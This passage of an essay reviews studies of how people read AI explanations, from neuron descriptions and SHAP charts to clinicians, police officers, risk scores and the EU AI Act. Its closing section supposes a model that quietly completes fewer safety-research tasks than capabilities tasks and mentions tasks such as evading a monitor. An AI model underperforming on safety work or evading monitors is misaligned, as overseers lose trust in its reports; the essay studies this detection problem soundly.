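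For a person trying to follow a model's answer, the number of neurons kept matters more than their share of the total. Tigges and colleagues' model kept 320 neurons in each layer. In a model with 40 layers, that comes to 12,800 neurons per token, and nobody can read 12,800 descriptions to understand one word. Software might pick out the few neurons that matter most, but it would have to identify them correctly.

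Another useful check would be to run the same agents on an untrained copy of Qwen. Cammarata's claim would be much stronger if they found one main job for very few of its neurons, but if they found one for most, the 90% would reflect the agents more than the network. Tigges and colleagues include a related comparison with random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons.

Even a clear success in that test wouldn't answer Nanda's objection, which is about how useful the descriptions are. Researchers could test this by hiding a harmful behaviour in a model and asking several teams to find it. One team would have the neuron descriptions, another a sparse autoencoder, and a third only the model's outputs and reasoning text. If the first team regularly did better, readable neurons would be more important than Nanda suggests. If it didn't, Nanda could be right about their importance even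 if Cammarata is right about the neurons themselves.

The hidden behaviour in a test should appear only in unusual situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one of the original reasons for interpretability research was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. A description of a network that works on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts that trigger such behaviour.

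### What non-experts do with readings of a model

Some tools now let non-experts look at a model's internal states in a web browser. PatchLens shows the logit lens as a grid of words and lets users perform activation patching by dragging one cell onto another. Its makers ran a study with 61 non-experts that compared it with Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of a language model's parts.

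The groups' scores on a knowledge test were too close to show which tool taught more, but the researchers rightly don't conclude that the tools are equally good. With 32 people in one group and 29 in the other, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The harm from visible apartment formulas was at most about half that size, so this study could easily have missed an effect that large.

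People's behaviour differed much more. With PatchLens, 21 of 32 participants wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 with Transformer Explainer, which also accepts users' own text. PatchLens users also reported less mental effort, and they had more difficulty with the interface than with the material. Writing prompts lets people test their own ideas, which is hard to do with a fixed example. But a person can run many experiments without learning how to interpret them. In the earlier workshop, nine of the ten students who finished found something potentially interesting, but they struggled to design experiments to test whether it was true in general.

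In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had participants design a chatbot for emotional support by writing its standing instructions. Some participants saw a circular chart showing predictions, based on the model's internal states, of how empathetic, toxic or sycophantic (flattering users and never challenging them) the chatbot would be.

For each trait, the researchers wrote opposing instructions, such as to respond with compassion or with detachment. They had a small Llama model answer 40 questions under each of ten instructions and kept the answers that clearly showed the intended behaviour. To get a direction for empathy, they subtracted the average internal state for detached answers from the average for compassionate ones. They then scored a new chatbot's empathy by how far the internal state at the end of its instructions pointed in that direction.

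The chart was meant to help participants revise their instructions, but it didn't change how they revised them. They liked the chart, and it raised their trust in the chatbot, which doesn't help if the chatbot they designed is toxic.

Participants also misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. Karny and colleagues take this as a reason to give people such tools, but they compared people's judgements with the model's internal activations, not with what the chatbots later said. If the direction for a trait predicted the chatbot's behaviour poorly, a person whose guess differed from the chart might have been right about that behaviour. The random-network check would also help here, because a network that has learned nothing still produces a score for every trait.

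### Teaching chess players what a network has learned

Experts can sometimes learn from a network's internal workings even when they can't put everything they learn into words. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to teach chess grandmasters some of the knowledge in AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. A November 2026 article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, based on MIT Technology Review, reports that the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts by solving chess puzzles, without any verbal explanation. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they consciously understood some of the ideas behind the program's moves.

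The players' improvement on chess puzzles is better evidence of learning than a rating of trust or understanding, because players can get a puzzle wrong. But practice with puzzles could explain some of the improvement, and it is hard to judge how fully the players understood the concepts. They also already knew far more about chess than most users know about anything they ask a chatbot about.

The method may not work as well outside chess. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and physicists must be able to explain a result to colleagues, while a grandmaster can use a good move without explaining it. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, probably soon. He considers that unacceptable but thinks other tools, perhaps including AI, could break such solutions into pieces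 small enough for people to follow.

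## How professionals and organisations read the systems they use

The inspectors who worked better with heatmaps knew what a good circuit board looks like, and the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero already knew chess. Knowing the subject should help people notice when an AI system is wrong, and so should knowing how models and explanation tools work. A hospital or police force that buys an AI system needs its staff to have enough of at least one of these kinds of knowledge.

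### Data scientists with explanation tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested whether explanation tools help data scientists find the problems they meet at work. They gave eleven people at a large technology company a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, using data from the 1994 US census. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, which is a common way to fill in missing values. The model then predicted high incomes for 38-year-olds, and the chart for age had a spike at 38.

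Some participants used SHAP to explain a model made of decision trees. Others used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can read the curves directly. Participants then answered questions designed to bring out six problems.

| Problem | Noticed by (out of 11) |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve a model | 8 |
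| Many high earners had a false age of 38 | 4 |
| Two columns held the same information about education | 3 |
| The bands for weekly working hours were arbitrary | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

A data scientist could get the first two from general training. The other four were faults in the data, and participants found them in only 11 of 44 chances, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. One participant saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Nobody did the task without a tool, so we can't tell from the study whether the charts made people less careful.

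A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience used the same data. The researchers showed half of them charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment.

Only 5.6% of respondents accurately described what the scores represented on charts of individual predictions, and 1.9% did for the other two chart types. About half didn't understand the score axis at all, and many of these mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

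People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts somewhat more accurately, gave lower deployment ratings and had less confidence that the explanations were reasonable. The correlation between experience and confidence was −0.17, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation between people, although Kaur and colleagues call the relationship strong. People also read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, which supports Rudin's preference for models that people can read.

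A good tutorial may also help. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten machine learning practitioners successfully answered questions using a tool that shows how strongly each fact favours one outcome over another. But they struggled with prior class probabilities, which are how common each outcome is before considering the facts of a case. People who don't understand these probabilities also have trouble reading risk scores.

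Experts and beginners may also make different mistakes. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, gave 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists SHAP charts for a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2%, with similar confidence. With groups this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. Many of the questions were also about the charts themselves, which favoured the novices because they studied the charts closely.

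The novices tended to treat SHAP as the truth. One remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, and found that a new prediction fitted this, although women survived far more often. Several experts instead noticed that a few odd data points had distorted some outputs, but blamed SHAP when the fault lay in the data or the model. Only two experts distinguished the tool's faults from the model's.

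### Why bare numbers impress people

*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment in which people with and without a background in AI watched videos of three robots. Each robot crossed a field of rolling boulders and flowing lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots behaved identically, but one explained its actions in sentences, another used sentences but gave no reasons, and the third displayed only numbers.

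The numbers were Q-values, which estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring. If the values were 7.2 for left and 6.9 for right, they would show that the robot rated left higher, but not whether the danger on the right was a boulder or lava. Participants couldn't even tell which action the robot rated higher, because nobody told them what the numbers were or which action each belonged to.

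People with and without a background in AI both put unwarranted faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. Those with a background in AI associated mathematics with logical thinking, and some expected to be able to use the numbers later, even though they couldn't understand them yet. Those without one thought that a robot with such an incomprehensible language must be intelligent.

The experiment suggests that numbers should at least carry a label such as "estimated reward for turning left", since even specialists may not treat a missing label as a warning. It doesn't show that an engineer would rely on unlabelled numbers at work, because participants were giving opinions about imaginary robots and had nothing at stake.

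### Clinicians who see explanations

Doctors may know little about an AI system, but they know a great deal about what it is assessing. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a research review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. As with the apartment prices, nearly all of the benefit came from the prediction.

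*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did find a benefit, but it used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such cases, anything that makes clinicians accept the advice more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them judge the advice. The study therefore can't show whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice, which is the main safety question.

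In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of the 22 clinicians interviewed worried about bad AI advice that sounds confident. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes usually show, for instance through "the uncertainty in their voice". AI, by contrast, may give a wrong answer confidently, and a junior doctor may not feel able to question it. These findings are opinions about a risk and don't show how often such mistakes happen.

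Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, observed eight professionals doing something close to their normal work. Sleep scorers mark arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and movement. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. A neural network suggested where arousals began. One version showed only these suggestions, while the other also showed its confidence, the threshold for making a suggestion, and the signals that had contributed most.

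On a ten-point scale, the scorers rated their trust in the explained version at 8.8 and in the unexplained version at 7.3. They rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4, so on average they trusted the explained system slightly more than themselves. All eight said they understood the explanations completely.

Whether the system deserved this trust depends on who decides what counts as an arousal. The network had learned from labels made at one clinic, and Kraft and colleagues used these labels as their main standard. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls with missed events and false alarms. Scorers averaged 0.42 alone and 0.56 with the network, which scored 0.70 by itself. But scorers showed no such improvement with the network when the standard was a consensus built mainly from their own unaided markings. At least some of the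 gain therefore came from scorers adopting that clinic's labelling habits.

One scorer clearly trusted the system too much. They said it had marked 95% of arousals correctly, but only 62% of its suggestions matched the clinic's labels. On two recordings with 160 labelled arousals, the network marked 210 and the scorer, after seeing its suggestions, marked 311. In a later session with the unexplained version, the same scorer looked only at the suggestions, accepted nearly all of them and outperformed everyone else, because the network did well on that recording. Such a success could easily encourage the habit of checking only the suggestions, which leaves undetected any arousal the network misses.

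Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers marked a recording by hand first and then used the network to check it. They calculated this figure after dividing each score by the network's own score. The raw F1 scores were 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, a difference of 13%. The recordings in the two conditions also came from different patients, which may explain part of the difference. When scorers used the network from the start, the scores were 0.54 with explanations and 0.58 without.

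Explanations also roughly doubled the median time scorers needed. One scorer thought the explained version had made the work much faster. That was true when the network helped from the start, but when this scorer used it to check manual scoring, the explained version took about twice as long as the unexplained one.

### Whether context corrects a system

Professionals often know things about a case that a system doesn't. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, looked for this advantage in policing. Twelve retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police experience decided where to send a patrol. In each of eight rounds, they read notes with local information, chose a place, saw an AI system's choice and then made a final decision. Some participants saw the AI's reasons as text, some as visuals,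 some as both, and some saw no reasons.

The officers who saw both text and visuals reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. But each condition had only about three officers. No type of explanation helped either group judge when to follow the AI.

The officers chose correctly in about four of the eight rounds and the other participants in about three. The AI was right in four rounds, so a person who always copied it would have done about as well as the officers. Someone who always followed the notes would have done better, because they pointed to the right place in five rounds.

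The officers approached the task more independently than the other participants. Three quarters of the officers described an analytical approach, while 42% of the others simply followed the AI. But the officers got no more answers right than the AI did. The researchers took the right answers from a table they had drawn up, not from real crimes, so years of police work may not have helped. The study is therefore only weak evidence for or against the idea that people can use their knowledge of the context to correct a system.

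Context can help only if staff are allowed to act on it. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend preserving officers' discretion and note that police in Germany have less freedom to depart from an AI recommendation. An officer there might know that roadworks have closed the suggested street and still have to justify going elsewhere.

### What a deployer needs to know besides the mechanism

A hospital could understand every calculation in the sleep network and still misread its output. An "arousal" in that output is an event that resembles those marked by about five people at one clinic. Other scorers might disagree, because agreement among the scorers in the study was only about 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

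*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends asking how the developers defined a model's target variable, which is what the model learns to predict. A tool described as predicting deterioration may have learned to predict transfers to intensive care. If the unit was full and a patient got worse on an ordinary ward, the training records would count that patient as stable. The tool would then partly predict what the hospital did, like the pneumonia model that gave asthmatic patients a low risk.

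The guide also tells clinicians to ask whether the developers studied patients like theirs. This can matter for a system's explanations as well as its predictions. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that assesses surgeons' skill. The researchers trained it at one hospital and compared how reliable its explanations were for surgeons operating on prostate glands of different sizes. The explanations were more reliable for one group at that hospital, equally reliable for both at a second, and more reliable for the other group at a third. A buyer at the third hospital who had seen only the first hospital's results would have expected the wrong group to get the less reliable explanations.

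A threshold, the level at which a system raises an alarm, contains a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Kraft and colleagues chose theirs to maximise the F2 score,

F2 = 5 × hits / (5 × hits + 4 × misses + false alarms).

This formula gives one missed arousal the same weight as four false alarms. Four of the eight scorers wanted a higher threshold, which would produce fewer suggestions, and one wanted a lower one. A scorer who favoured a higher threshold preferred to add a few missed arousals rather than delete many false ones. People can disagree about this trade-off while agreeing on how the network works.

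### Reading "8 out of 10"

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that ranks patients by estimated risk, divides them into ten equal groups, and gives each patient a score from 1 to 10. A score of 8 means only that the patient is in the third-highest group, but a nurse reads it as an 80% chance that the patient will deteriorate. The invented figures below are for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom deteriorate.

| Score | Patients | Patients who deteriorate | Actual risk |
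|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| 7 | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 8 | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| 9 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 23 | 23% |

The actual risk at a score of 8 is 6%, so the nurse's estimate is more than thirteen times the true figure. Even a patient with a score of 10 probably won't deteriorate. The tool is still useful, because patients with a 10 deteriorate almost 29 times as often as those with a score of 5 or less. The nurse has misread an accurate ranking. A line of text saying that about 6 in 100 patients with this score deteriorate would correct the mistake, but a chart of the facts behind the score would not.

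The same score can also mean different risks at different hospitals. If another hospital ranks its patients in the same way but only 1% of them deteriorate, an 8 there might mean a risk of about 1.2%, even though the ranking could be just as good. This is why prior probabilities, which the machine learning practitioners found difficult, matter in practice.

The hospital also has to decide which scores should trigger a check by a doctor.

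| Alarm at | Patients checked | Deteriorating patients found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | 100 | 23 | 27 | 77 |
| 9 or more | 200 | 33 | 17 | 167 |
| 8 or more | 300 | 39 | 11 | 261 |

Lowering the threshold from 9 to 8 finds six more patients and causes 94 more false alarms, or about 16 for each patient found. If a check takes 20 minutes, the 100 extra checks take 33 hours. An alarm is worthwhile when

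risk > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the hospital should check patients with a score of 8 but not those with a 7. If a miss is only four times as bad, as in the F2 formula, the threshold is 20% and the hospital should check only patients with a 10. The developer can't set one threshold for every hospital, because how bad a false alarm is depends on how many doctors are on duty and what else they would be doing.

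### What the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for reading such outputs correctly between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. Its rules are strictest for high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, lending and medicine. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions and make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

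These duties don't apply yet. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 in some cases and 2 August 2028 in others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The Act covers the right things. A nurse who reads an instruction sheet that complies with Article 13 should learn that an 8 is a rank, and Article 26 gives staff the authority they need to use context to correct a system. But the evidence suggests that instructions alone won't be enough. Kaur and colleagues gave their participants tutorials that explained the scores, but hardly anyone could say afterwards what the scores were. The sleep scorers had a video, written instructions, an interactive tour, a training session and a moderator, and one still believed the system was 95% correct.

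More specific help has worked better, such as the notice about apartments with odd layouts and the chatbot that pointed out people's misreadings. Both addressed a particular mistake close to when people were likely to make it. A general warning about automation bias isn't tied to a particular mistake or moment, though none of these studies tested one.

Competence is also hard to establish. When Naqvi and colleagues first advertised their study, they received 400 responses with high scores on a validated test of AI literacy. Interviews showed that most of these respondents knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. A hospital that gave its staff an online course and a quiz could have the same problem. It would learn more by showing staff ten realistic cases, including some with wrong advice, and asking how many out of 100 patients with the score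 shown in each case will deteriorate.

### When the builders have full access

Developers can read their models' weights and training records and don't depend on anyone else's instructions, but they can still misread a model's work. Suppose a developer uses its own model for research. The model completes 10% of coding tasks when the instructions present the work as safety research, and 16% of equally difficult tasks when they present it as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful.

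A person who saw only one result could not tell whether the framing mattered, because most tasks fail under either framing (90% and 84%). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, the developer would need about 490 independent tasks under each framing.

Finding the gap would not explain it. The instructions for the safety tasks might be less clear, or training might have taught the model to treat some of these tasks, such as writing text that evades a monitor, as harmful. The developer could rewrite the instructions and measure again. If the gap closed, unclear wording was probably the cause. If it remained, the developer might try training the model to refuse such tasks openly, so that researchers would at least know when it had not done the work.
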